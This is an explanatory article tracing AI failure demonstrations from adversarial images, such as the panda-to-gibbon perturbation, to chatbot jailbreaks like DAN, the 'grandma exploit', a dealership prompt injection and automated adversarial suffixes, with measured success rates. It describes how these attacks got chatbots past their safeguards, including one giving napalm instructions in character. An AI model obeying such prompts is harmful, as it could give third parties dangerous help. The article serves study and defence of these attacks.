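# From adversarial images to chatbot jailbreaks: how public demonstrations of AI failure changed after 2022

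## What is an adversarial image, and what is a jailbreak?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The best-known ones are photographs with changes too small for a person to notice. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model, usually a chatbot, to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent, such as helping with a crime. Researchers, journalists and officials have used both as demonstrations, meaning concrete failures shown to an audience as evidence for a wider claim about artificial intelligence (AI).

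Through the 2010s, the standard demonstration of AI failure was an altered image. Jailbreaks largely replaced it after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by June 2026 they had begun to affect government policy. That month, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Their developer believed a reported jailbreak was the reason and switched both models off for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

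### From pixels to a label

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and outputs a label from a fixed list. It receives the picture as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. GoogLeNet, the network that *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) introduced, takes images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers. The network's layers multiply these numbers by weights, add up the products and pass the totals on. The last layer produces a score for each of 1,000 possible labels. A function called softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The classifier outputs the label with the largest number, and that number is its confidence. A label can have high confidence and still be wrong, because high confidence means only that its score was far above the others.

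A training program runs labelled pictures through the network, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. The program finds that direction from the gradient, which lists how quickly the error changes as each weight changes. With the weights held fixed, the same calculation shows how the error would change if any one pixel value rose or fell, so an attacker can change the pixels to increase the error. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, said in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model."

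### The panda and the gibbon

The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified picture that would make a network give it a label of their choice. They found one for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. This contradicted the general assumption among computer vision researchers that a tiny change to a picture would not affect its label. In one set of randomly chosen photographs, every altered picture was classified as "ostrich". A classifier of handwritten digits was still right about half the time when random noise made the images hardly readable, but the calculated changes reduced its accuracy to zero.

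The picture that became the emblem of the problem appeared a year later, when Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave GoogLeNet a photograph of a panda. The network labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then added a perturbation, the name for the change that turns an ordinary input into an adversarial one. To a person the photograph looked the same as before. GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, so it was much surer of the wrong answer than it had been of the right one. They calculated the perturbation in a single step:

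x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

- x is the original image as a list of numbers, and x′ is the altered image.
- y is the correct label, here "panda".
- θ stands for the network's weights, which the attacker leaves alone.
- J is the cost, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability.
- ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the cost with respect to the image. It holds one slope for each input number.
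- sign keeps only the direction of each slope, as +1 or −1 (or 0 where the slope is flat).
- ε is the size of the step, 0.007 in the panda picture.

Every input number therefore moves by the same small amount, up or down, whichever increases the cost function. A step of 0.007 corresponds to the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The formula pushes the image away from "panda" without specifying a new label, and this image happened to be classified as "gibbon". OpenAI's account of the demonstration says the perturbation was calculated to produce "gibbon", but that would be a targeted attack, which needs a slightly different formula.

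Why should so small a change have so large an effect? Goodfellow and colleagues answered with a much simpler model, a linear one, whose score is just each input times its weight, all added up. Move every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and every product in the sum grows. If there are n inputs and the average size of a weight is m, the score rises by ε × m × n. Take GoogLeNet's 150,528 inputs and suppose an average weight of 0.01. The rise is then

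0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 10.5

Each input contributes only 0.00007, but all the contributions have the same sign. If one class's score rises by 10.5 and the others stay the same, the odds softmax gives that class increase more than 36,000-fold. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel. If every weight had a size of exactly 0.01 and a coin toss decided the direction of each shift, the score would typically move by about 0.03.

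The weight of 0.01 is only an illustration, and GoogLeNet is not a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that modern networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen, because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. Their main evidence was that this crude recipe works on whole test sets. With a larger step of 0.25, which leaves handwritten digits easy for people to read, a simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. A deeper network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. But in *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) treat the cause of adversarial examples as an open question, and cite work in which the linear account fails for large perturbations and for specially trained linear classifiers. Researchers still use and improve the recipe, which works even if the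 explanation is wrong.

Calculating the gradient requires the network's weights, which owners of commercial systems seldom release. An attacker without them can sometimes build an attack on a different model and use it against the target. An attack that works on both models is said to transfer. Szegedy and colleagues found transfer in their first experiments, even between networks trained on entirely separate sets of images. Among six small digit classifiers, between 2% and 87% of the images altered to fool one model also fooled another, depending on the pair. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that models trained for the same task end up with similar weights, so a change that fools one often fools another.

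The early demonstrations fed image files directly into the network, which left open whether a camera would blur away such fine changes. Two groups tested this in 2017 with physical objects. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier they had built classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in 84.8% of the video frames they filmed from a moving car. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) 3D-printed a turtle that a standard classifier labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs, a target they had picked at random.

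Cars on sale have proved harder to fool. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published sign-hiding attacks, including the sticker method, on four commercial vehicle models. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and vehicle, 28 had no effect and the other two worked every time. One likely reason is that these cars store a detected sign until they have passed it. An attack that hides a sign must therefore work throughout the approach, while one that makes the car detect a false sign needs to work only once.

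The panda image never endangered anyone. Carlini concedes the same about his favourite example, a tabby cat that a classifier labels "guacamole", but values it as a sign of something fundamental about machine learning. Researchers still use the panda to introduce the subject, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

### How a chatbot learns to refuse

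A chatbot runs on a language model, a network trained on a very large body of writing to produce text piece by piece. That writing includes dangerous material, and a model trained only to be helpful will help with dangerous requests too. Developers therefore add safety training, which teaches the model to refuse certain requests.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI does this. In the first stage, the developers attach a written safety policy to a sample request, and a model reasons through the policy and answers. A second model filters out unsafe answers. The developers then remove the policy text and train the chatbot on the request and the good answer, so that it learns to follow the policy without being shown it. In the second stage, the chatbot writes many answers, and scoring models reward some more than others.

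OpenAI trained its older models either to comply in full or to refuse. Yuan and colleagues show the weakness of this approach with o3, which was trained this way. They asked it for the same technical details about igniting pyrotechnic material in two wordings. It answered the neutral wording in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. The information was equally usable in both cases, but the training had tied refusal to the user's apparent intent.

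For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI changed the reward used in training. One model scores an answer's safety from 0 to 1, another scores its helpfulness from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two. A very helpful answer that seriously breaks the policy gets 1 × 0 = 0. A bare refusal might get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, while a refusal that points to a safe alternative might get 0.6. Training therefore favors answers that give whatever help is safe, and the wording of the request matters less than the content of the answer. Because the model still learns from examples, a safe answer is likely for requests that resemble the ones in training, but it isn't guaranteed for requests in a very different form.

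Safety training is one of several safeguards. In its 2026 account of Fable 5's protections against misuse for hacking, Anthropic also lists controls on who gets access, monitoring after the fact, and safeguard classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests or answers and block those that look harmful.

A jailbreak gets past these protections through the input alone, without changing the model's weights. The attacker often needs only the standard chat window. Some jailbreaks are ordinary prose, such as DAN, a role-play prompt that early ChatGPT users passed around. Others include an adversarial suffix, a string found by automated search that looks like gibberish. Carlini sees the same problem here as with images. A model can behave well in normal use, but how it behaves when someone is trying to make it fail is an open question.

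Jailbreaks differ greatly in how much they unlock. A universal jailbreak is one method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden requests, and a narrow jailbreak unlocks one or a few. Anthropic leaned on this distinction in June 2026, when it objected that the government had acted on a narrow jailbreak and that no tester had yet found a universal one for Fable 5. The company had an obvious interest in drawing the line there. The distinction is useful anyway, though it is really a scale: the severity ratings that Anthropic later proposed grade a jailbreak partly by how many different attack tasks the same technique works on. (Image researchers use "universal" in another sense, for a single perturbation that works on many different pictures.)

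The word "jailbreak" is sometimes disputed. *'It's not a jailbreak'* (Ma, 2026) reported a cybersecurity chief executive's view that the research behind the June restrictions was defensive work and should not be called a jailbreak.

### What a jailbreak is not

News coverage often puts jailbreaks alongside other chatbot failures that have different causes. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, such as a citation to a court case that never took place. An ordinary wrong answer is a mistake such as an arithmetic error or a misread question. Neither needs an attacker. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (Mozes, He and colleagues, 2023) cites a classification that also separates factual and reasoning errors from deliberate attacks.

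Unlike a hallucination, which is bad because it is false, a jailbroken answer does the most harm when it is true. A jailbroken model may still hallucinate, however, and invent the instructions it gives. Anthropic therefore rates a jailbreak as less severe if its output is so unreliable that only an expert could pick out the parts that work.

Prompt injection is easy to confuse with jailbreaking because both are attacks through text, but in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. In a prompt injection, someone else hides hostile instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email. For example, a person might ask an assistant to summarise an inbox in which one message contains an instruction to forward private files to a stranger. If the assistant obeys, the user is the victim and may never find out.

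An input can be both an adversarial image and a jailbreak. Some chatbots accept pictures, and Mozes and colleagues describe an experiment in which a perturbed image led one such model to write harmful text that it otherwise declined to write. Most demonstrations are clearly one or the other, and failure is judged differently in each case. Anyone can check whether a picture of a panda has been labelled correctly, but whether a chatbot's answer counts as forbidden help depends on a policy that the developer wrote. Carlini points out that nobody has a mathematical function that returns 1 for bomb-making instructions and 0 for everything else.

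| | Adversarial image | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker alters | Pixel values, or the surface of an object | The wording of a request, or text added to it |
| Who notices | Often nobody: the picture looks normal, or the stickers pass for graffiti | The user, who intends it, and anyone who reads the exchange |
| What counts as failure | A label that a person can see is wrong | An answer that the developer's rules forbid, even if it is accurate |
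| Who could come to harm | Nobody in the panda's case; road users if a car misreads a sign | Mainly third parties, if the user acts on the answer |

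## How did chatbot screenshots become public evidence about AI?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, free to anyone who signed up. By the end of the day, users had found several ways around its refusals, according to *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*, a blog post that gathered their Twitter screenshots. The post concluded from them that if a model has a dangerous ability, someone will find a way to use it, however much the developer tunes its answers. It also included a failed attempt and noted signs that OpenAI was already adding restrictions.

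In December 2022 the blog Astral Codex Ten described a routine that follows every corporate chatbot release, in which the company tries to prevent offensive output and reporters try to produce it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay and Meta's language model Galactica were both withdrawn early after headlines about what they wrote. With ChatGPT, the public could try this too. In *A new AI game*, written within a week of ChatGPT's release, Willison (2022) described a game of getting it to suggest crimes and called it by far the most accessible interface to a language model he had seen. Making another adversarial image like the panda took some code and a network's weights, but a ChatGPT user needed only a browser and could publish the result as a screenshot.

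### A word borrowed from phones

Jailbreaking a device means removing limits that its maker built in. The word acquired this meaning among iPhone owners, though it may go back to Unix, an older family of operating systems, where a "jail" confines a program to one part of the file system. In February 2023, Vice compared ChatGPT users who wanted to free the chatbot from its rules to phone owners who had wanted to run apps that Apple did not allow.

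Pero's *Meet the Jailbreakers Hypnotizing ChatGPT Into Bomb-Building* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling an interviewer that he had once worked on jailbreaking an iPhone and found it "very strange to be on the other side". Altman thought people jailbroke ChatGPT because OpenAI had not yet worked out how to give them enough control over it, and he expected the need to shrink as OpenAI solved that problem.

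The comparison between chatbot and phone jailbreaks is partly misleading. Apple and OpenAI can both close a gap with an update, but a phone jailbreak makes a lasting change to the software on a device its owner holds, while a chatbot jailbreak affects only the conversation in which someone uses it. The term is also flattering, because it makes the jailbreaker sound like a customer taking charge of his own property. Several of the people behind the most famous early jailbreak saw themselves roughly that way.

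### DAN

DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", began on Reddit in mid-December 2022. The prompt told ChatGPT to answer as a character not bound by OpenAI's rules. Role-play had already appeared in the release-day screenshots, but DAN had a name and a text that anyone could copy. It also had the forum r/ChatGPT, which Garbage Day's *Redditors Created A System For Threatening ChatGPT* described as "one big crowdsourced project" to make the chatbot misbehave.

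Accounts differ on who first posted the DAN jailbreak, but a Reddit user called walkerspider has a better claim than another user, Seabout. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023) credits walkerspider, as do most other reports, and two news organisations interviewed him as DAN's creator. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* credits Seabout with the first instructional guide, on 15 December, though someone else could easily have posted the jailbreak before then. A screenshot from walkerspider in Kotaku's *Oh No, ChatGPT AI Has Been Jailbroken To Be More Reckless* contains the date 14 December, a day before Seabout's guide, but that date is part of the chatbot's answer and Kotaku thought it was wrong.

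Walker, a 22-year-old college student who gave The Washington Post only his first name, wrote the prompt in about an hour and a half of testing. He said he wanted to see whether he could get around ChatGPT's restrictions and to show that they "aren't necessarily that strict". Other users on the forum were making "evil" versions of ChatGPT, but Walker told Getahun (*Breaking ChatGPT*, 2023) that he meant his to be neutral. He also said the restrictions were blocking content that probably should have been allowed.

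His screenshots put ChatGPT's usual answer beside DAN's. When he asked for the date and time, ChatGPT said it could not provide them, while DAN gave both. When he asked for its thoughts on Hitler, ChatGPT said it had no opinions. DAN said its thoughts were "complex and multifaceted" and called Hitler "a product of his time". The Washington Post quoted those phrases. Kotaku printed the whole answer, which also acknowledges "many heinous atrocities" and reads more like a weak school essay than propaganda.

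Other users got DAN to blame the CIA for President Kennedy's death, predict the day AI would escape human control, and tell a tame joke about a woman crossing the road. A user got the harshest widely shared line, which endorsed violence and discrimination, by asking for a sentence that would break OpenAI's rules.

Hardly any of this could have helped someone commit a crime, but the side-by-side answers were persuasive because they suggested that ChatGPT could do things it refused to do. That was true for the Hitler question. But according to Kotaku, ChatGPT had no way of looking up the date, so its refusal was accurate and DAN's confident answer was a hallucination.

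Within days, some users found that the prompt had stopped working. They reworded it until it worked again and numbered the versions. Know Your Meme dates DAN 2.0 to 16 December 2022 and DAN 3.0 to 9 January 2023. On 4 February, the user SessionGloomy posted DAN 5.0, which added a points game where the character would "die" if it refused too often. DAN 6.0 and a shorter variant, SAM ("Simple DAN"), followed on 7 February.

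SessionGloomy wrote that the game could scare ChatGPT into saying almost anything. Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told The Washington Post that such models do not think and only predict which word is likely to come next. In the writing they learn from, people who receive a death threat often give in, so giving in is a plausible way for the text to continue.

Users assumed that OpenAI was closing the gaps as they found them. The company declined to discuss DAN with either The Washington Post or Vice, so its response to this prompt is uncertain. Its technology chief, Mira Murati, had said in December that the company was updating ChatGPT's model every week. A press account quoted by Willison (2023) describes one method, in which a chatbot attacks another chatbot and the developers add the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data in the hope that it learns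 to ignore them. Sean McGregor, who founded the Responsible AI Collaborative, told Getahun that jailbreakers were doing similar work for OpenAI by supplying examples. Because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently from one try to the next, a user whose prompt suddenly failed could not tell whether OpenAI had blocked it or the chatbot had just happened to respond differently that time.

### The coverage of February 2023

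Walker's post reached the top of r/ChatGPT in December, but few people outside the forum noticed. DAN 5.0 reached a wider audience. On 5 February a Twitter user, Justine Moore, posted about it and received almost 7,300 likes in a day, by Know Your Meme's count. Another DAN tweet from the same day got about five likes. The timing also suited a story about chatbots out of control, because Microsoft and Google were just then announcing chatbots for their search engines. Vice, Kotaku and The Washington Post all covered DAN that month.

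Writers and jailbreakers used similar screenshots to support different claims. The Washington Post treated them as a warning that large companies were rushing out a technology with flimsy restrictions. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, told Vice that safety measures added after the main training are "inherently limited", because a model that has learned from toxic text will tend to leak it.

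The people who made DAN mostly objected to ChatGPT's restrictions. David Blunk, who wrote DAN 3.0, told Getahun that he wanted OpenAI to act responsibly but that ChatGPT had become too restrictive. The creator of DAN 6.0 told Vice that he wanted to expose the chatbot's political bias, and SessionGloomy described jailbreaking to Pero as a response to "needless, over-the-top censorship". SessionGloomy had also told Getahun that he did it for fun and to see how popular his post would be compared with those of the other DAN makers.

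A screenshot of a chatbot giving a forbidden answer is equally good evidence that a rule is too easy to break and that the rule covers too much. Some demonstrators therefore chose content that almost nobody would defend. Writers for Lawfare, which covers law and national security, published offensive material about women, Jews and the Holocaust that they had obtained from ChatGPT. They said that how easily they had obtained it should be a red flag for OpenAI.

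Many people who tried DAN got much less out of it. In *How To 'Jailbreak' ChatGPT With The DAN 5.0 Prompt*, Gorrell reported two Reddit comments describing failure for every one claiming success. In his own test, ChatGPT adopted the character but would not help him steal candy from a gas station. Reporters at Vice also got the DAN character, but it refused to tell them the worst word it knew or a government secret.

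These failures do not show that anyone faked the screenshots, because OpenAI was changing ChatGPT from week to week and the testers asked for different things. But people seldom post their failed attempts, so nobody could tell from the screenshots how often DAN worked.

### What a year of shared prompts looked like

By the spring of 2023, many users were trading the prompts themselves. Alex Albert ran a website, Jailbreak Chat, where visitors could add jailbreaks and vote on how well they worked. He told Fortune (2023) that a successful jailbreak felt like unlocking the next level of a video game. Researchers had also begun to treat this trade as evidence. *Jailbroken* (2023) cites the spread of ChatGPT jailbreaks on social media to show that models remain vulnerable despite safety training.

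Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) made the main measurement of this sharing in *Do Anything Now*. They collected 15,140 prompts, dating from December 2022 to December 2023, from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six servers on the chat service Discord, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. They mostly relied on users to identify the jailbreaks, counting a prompt if, for example, its author had tagged it as one or had posted it in a forum only for jailbreaks. This gave 1,405 jailbreak prompts, about 9% of the total. Three people then independently sorted a random sample of 400 prompts, and they agreed almost perfectly.

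The earliest DAN-type prompt in the collection dates from 8 January 2023, weeks after the posts by walkerspider and Seabout, so the collection cannot be used to determine which of those posts came first. It also counts only what people posted, not how many others copied a prompt and used it.

Of the 7,308 accounts in the data, 803 posted at least one jailbreak, and 632 of those posted only one. But 28 accounts kept producing jailbreaks for over 100 days, averaging nine each. The most active account, on Discord, shared 36 in 250 days and quickly adapted its prompts to newer models such as GPT-4.

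Shen and colleagues also identified 131 clusters of similar prompts, which they called "communities". They compared every pair of prompts by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, linked the pairs that were similar enough, and used an algorithm to pick out the densely linked clusters. About 91% of the clusters contained fewer than nine prompts, and these small ones lasted 42 days on average. The original DAN and its close variants belong to a cluster that the researchers named "Basic". It was the earliest and spread the most widely, but it stopped spreading after October 2023.

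Jailbreaks usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the websites about three weeks later. Some Discord users asked others not to share their prompts, apparently to keep them from being blocked. One cluster took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. The jailbreaks the public saw therefore came disproportionately from people who wanted an audience.

To find out how well the prompts worked, Shen and colleagues took five from each of the 11 largest clusters. They combined each prompt with 390 questions on 13 topics that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, and asked every combination five times:

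11 × 5 × 390 × 5 = 107,250

An attempt succeeded if the model answered the question rather than refusing or evading it. Five prompts succeeded in more than 95% of attempts on both GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT, and the newer GPT-4. The earliest of the five had been online for more than 240 days.

The figure of 0.95 needs some unpacking, because the 13 topics include legal opinions, financial advice and political lobbying alongside serious crime. GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions with no jailbreak at all. On lobbying, jailbreaks were actually a hindrance, and reduced the share of answers from 97% to 90%, partly because some prompts kept the model so firmly in character that it would not discuss campaign emails. Questions about illegal activity give a much clearer result:

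| GPT-3.5, questions about illegal activity | Share answered |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 5% |
| Average over the 55 jailbreak prompts | 52% |
| Most effective prompt | 100% |

Many Reddit users failed, even though the average jailbreak succeeded on 68.5% of all the questions, because their conditions were different. The researchers tested prompts from the most widely copied families on a fixed version of GPT-3.5 from March 2023, while the Reddit users were trying one prompt, a month earlier, on a product that kept changing.

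These rates are for 2023 models, and some were out of date before the year ended. When Shen and colleagues repeated the test on the GPT-3.5 version of 6 November 2023, the average success rate fell from 0.685 to 0.103, and the best prompt's rate was only 0.477. The new version would not even add one and one if the question came with one of the old prompts. The researchers suspected an unannounced safeguard that reacted to the prompts themselves. Their results are much firmer evidence of a fix than anything the Reddit users had in February. The fix was brittle, since small changes in wording raised the best result to 0.857. The 240 days refer to how long a prompt stayed online, and it may not have worked for all that time.

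### A grandmother, a car and a parcel

Three other cases spread well beyond the forums. In April 2023 someone on the social network Mastodon posted a screenshot of a conversation with Clyde, a chatbot that Discord ran on OpenAI's technology. A user had asked Clyde to play a dead grandmother whose bedtime stories were about making napalm, and it did, using terms of endearment. Kotaku's *People Are Using A ‘Grandma Exploit’ To Break AI* retold the exchange but left out the ingredients. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, also included the story in its monitor of AI incidents, in an entry dated 19 April, *Discord's AI Chatbot Clyde Tricked into Sharing Dangerous Instructions via 'Grandma Exploit'* (2023).

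As with DAN, copying the trick was not always easy. Gizmodo included a post from a user who at first could not get a version of it to work on ChatGPT. Deseret News relayed a report that OpenAI claimed to have fixed the loophole, and asked whether a company could ever address every such flaw.

In December 2023, Chris White, a musician and software engineer, was looking at cars on the website of a dealer in Watsonville, California, when he noticed that its chat window ran on ChatGPT. He asked it for a piece of computer code, and it wrote one. His screenshots spread from Mastodon to X, formerly Twitter, and other people began trying the chatbot themselves. One of them, Chris Bakke, got it to agree to sell him a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar and to call the offer legally binding. The Decoder explains that Bakke had told the chatbot to agree with whatever customers said and had dictated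 the "legally binding" wording himself. His post drew more than 20 million views, according to Colombia One's *Dealership AI Chatbot Sells Car for $1* (2024).

Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) pointed out that the offer was not binding. This case is unusual because someone could check the failed attempts to trick the chatbot as well as the successful ones. Aharon Horwitz, head of the company that supplied the chatbot, had logs of every request. He said that visitors had spent hours trying to make it misbehave and that far more attempts had failed than succeeded. He had a product to defend, but Business Insider read some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot often declined silly requests and kept to the subject of cars. Horwitz's company still shut it down on that dealer's site.

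A month later Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, was trying to trace a parcel through the delivery firm DPD's website. The chatbot could not help or put him through to a person, so he asked it for a joke, and then for a poem about a useless chatbot. According to the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*, when he asked it to exaggerate its hatred of the company, it called DPD "the worst delivery firm in the world". The chatbot also swore, and one post about the exchange drew 800,000 views in 24 hours. DPD blamed an error after a system update and disabled the part of the chatbot responsible.

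### Which of them were jailbreaks?

The grandmother bedtime story counts as a jailbreak because it got the chatbot Clyde to explain how to make napalm despite its safeguards against such requests. When another user asked Clyde for a cartoon episode about making napalm, it refused until he reworded the request.

In the case of the one-dollar car, Bakke overrode the dealer's own set-up, not OpenAI's safety training. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", distinguishes it from jailbreaking, and *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his distinction. In his terms, jailbreaking attacks the model's own safety filters, while prompt injection attacks an application that joins its developer's trusted instructions to untrusted text. That text can come from a customer typing into a shop's chat window as well as from a third party, so the one-dollar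 car counts as prompt injection.

Willison (2024) complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. The OECD's entry on the grandmother story does this. But even specialists do not agree on the terms. Pillar Security, a security company, notes that two standard catalogues of AI attacks list jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection. The distinction matters here because the two cases are evidence about different organisations. The grandmother story exposed a weakness in the safeguards around OpenAI's model, while the car story exposed a retailer that had put a general-purpose chatbot on its website with too few limits.

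White's computer code and Beauchamp's poem involved no attack. Both men simply asked, and nothing in the reports suggests that a safeguard stood in the way. The swearing is harder to classify. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings*, reports that DPD's chatbot first replied that it was not allowed to swear, then swore when Beauchamp asked it to anyway. If DPD had set such a rule to prevent abuse, this was a trivial jailbreak. But a chatbot's description of its own rules is weak evidence that they exist, and if the update had disabled the rule, as DPD's explanation might imply, Beauchamp had no safeguard to get around.

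## How did automatically found suffixes connect chatbots to the older image attacks?

People wrote DAN and the other shared prompts by hand, but researchers calculated the noise in the panda picture. In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues applied calculation to chatbots in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They ran a program that searched for text that, when added to the end of a harmful request, made open models, whose weights anyone can download, more likely to comply. The same text also worked on several closed chatbots, including ChatGPT.

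Some of the group had worked on images before. Matt Fredrikson had found weaknesses in image classifiers in 2020, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*. The group set out to attack only open chatbots, but Zifan Wang, one of its members, then tried the suffix on ChatGPT, and to everyone's surprise it worked. Zico Kolter said in a December 2023 talk, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, that he had thought he was "finally out" of adversarial attacks until this work pulled him back in.

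### Why text took longer than pixels

A program can change a pixel value slightly and check whether the error grows. Words can't be changed in such small steps. Even so, programs found nonsense strings that misled older language models. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* describes strings from 2019 that caused errors on many different inputs and transferred between models.

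Chatbots with safety training seemed harder to attack. In their June 2023 paper *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tried two existing text attacks on Vicuna, an open chatbot adapted from Meta's LLaMA model. The better attack got Vicuna to produce a chosen piece of toxic text in at most 8% of attempts. But altered pictures easily made open chatbots that accept images misbehave.

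Carlini and colleagues tested text attacks on cases where they knew a successful input existed. The attacks still failed to find it, so a failed search was poor evidence that a chatbot could resist attack. They predicted that better text attacks might give the same control over chatbots as altered images did. A month later, Zou and colleagues, whose team included both Carlini and Nasr, published such an attack.

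### Ninety-nine requests out of a hundred

Zou and colleagues built a test set called AdvBench, which includes 500 harmful instructions. For each of 100 of these, their program searched for a separate suffix that would work on Vicuna, and it succeeded 99 times. This was a small improvement over an older search method, which succeeded 95 times. The gap was much wider in a harder test, where Vicuna had to reproduce an exact harmful string. The program succeeded in 88 of 100 cases, and the older method in 25.

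A single suffix could also work for many requests. The researchers had the program build one using 25 instructions, then tried it on 100 others. It worked on 98% of them with Vicuna and 84% with Meta's Llama 2.

For the closed chatbots, the researchers used 388 new instructions with suffixes built on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco. Three suffixes were of ordinary length, and the fourth joined those three together.

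| Share of 388 requests counted as successes | No suffix | Best of the three original suffixes | Any of the four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| PaLM-2 (Google) | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

In their introduction, Zou and colleagues summarise these results as success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. The 84% figure is misleading for GPT-4, where the success rate was 46.9% in the detailed results and 53.6% in another passage. The 2.1% figure is for Claude 2 alone and amounts to about eight requests.

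The right-hand column is also generous to the attacker, because a request counts as a success if any of the four suffixes worked. PaLM-2 got even more chances. Its answers varied from one try to the next, so the researchers checked eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. If every answer has the same independent chance p of complying, the chance that at least one of eight does is

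1 − (1 − p)⁸

With p = 5.4%, this comes to about 36%, which is PaLM-2's rate in the middle column. Real requests vary in difficulty, so 5.4% is only an illustration, but it shows how much a rate per request can differ from a rate per answer.

### When is an answer a success?

Zou and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the model made "a reasonable attempt" at the task, and noted that deciding this might take human judgement. Later researchers describe the test as a search for refusal phrases. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) applied it that way, counting an answer as a success unless it contained one of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry".

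A chatbot can avoid every phrase on the list and still give no help. Nguyen and colleagues found an extreme case in a different kind of jailbreak, which translates the request into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Phrase matching counted 96.0% of these attempts as successes, while a language model instructed to look for specific and convincing answers counted 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

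Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, measured the inflation against human opinion. Five people rated 1,361 answers on a scale that the researchers converted to run from 0 to 1. Phrase matching scored the answers 0.48 higher on average than the people did, and even tended to rank the jailbreak methods in the wrong order. Souly and colleagues proposed a different score:

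score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. An answer that does not refuse but is neither specific nor convincing scores 1 × (0 + 0) / 2 = 0. Phrase matching would count the same answer as a full success.

The jailbreaks in that study came largely from social media and earlier papers, so one can't simply subtract 0.48 from the results for suffixes. Nguyen and colleagues later tested suffixes directly, as did *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025). Both studies scored the attack by phrase matching and also by a stricter method, with a language model as the judge.

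| Model under attack | Tested by | No refusal phrase | Stricter judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | Nguyen and colleagues | 90% | 34% |
| Llama 2 7B | Nguyen and colleagues | 34% | 18% |
| Qwen3 8B | Nguyen and colleagues | 74% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Tan and colleagues | 93.3% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Tan and colleagues | 68.7% | 39.9% |

The Vicuna result looks even weaker when compared with the success rate without an attack. Under the stricter judge, Nguyen and colleagues had 12 successes in 50 with the plain requests and 17 in 50 with suffixes. However, their search was half as long as the original, so their suffixes were probably weaker. The judges can also be wrong. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports that the choice of judge can change the conclusion about whether a jailbreak worked, and that answers that neither refuse nor clearly help are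 the hardest to classify.

AdvBench is repetitive. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among the 520 in their copy, so a suffix that works on one of them may score many times for what is essentially the same success.

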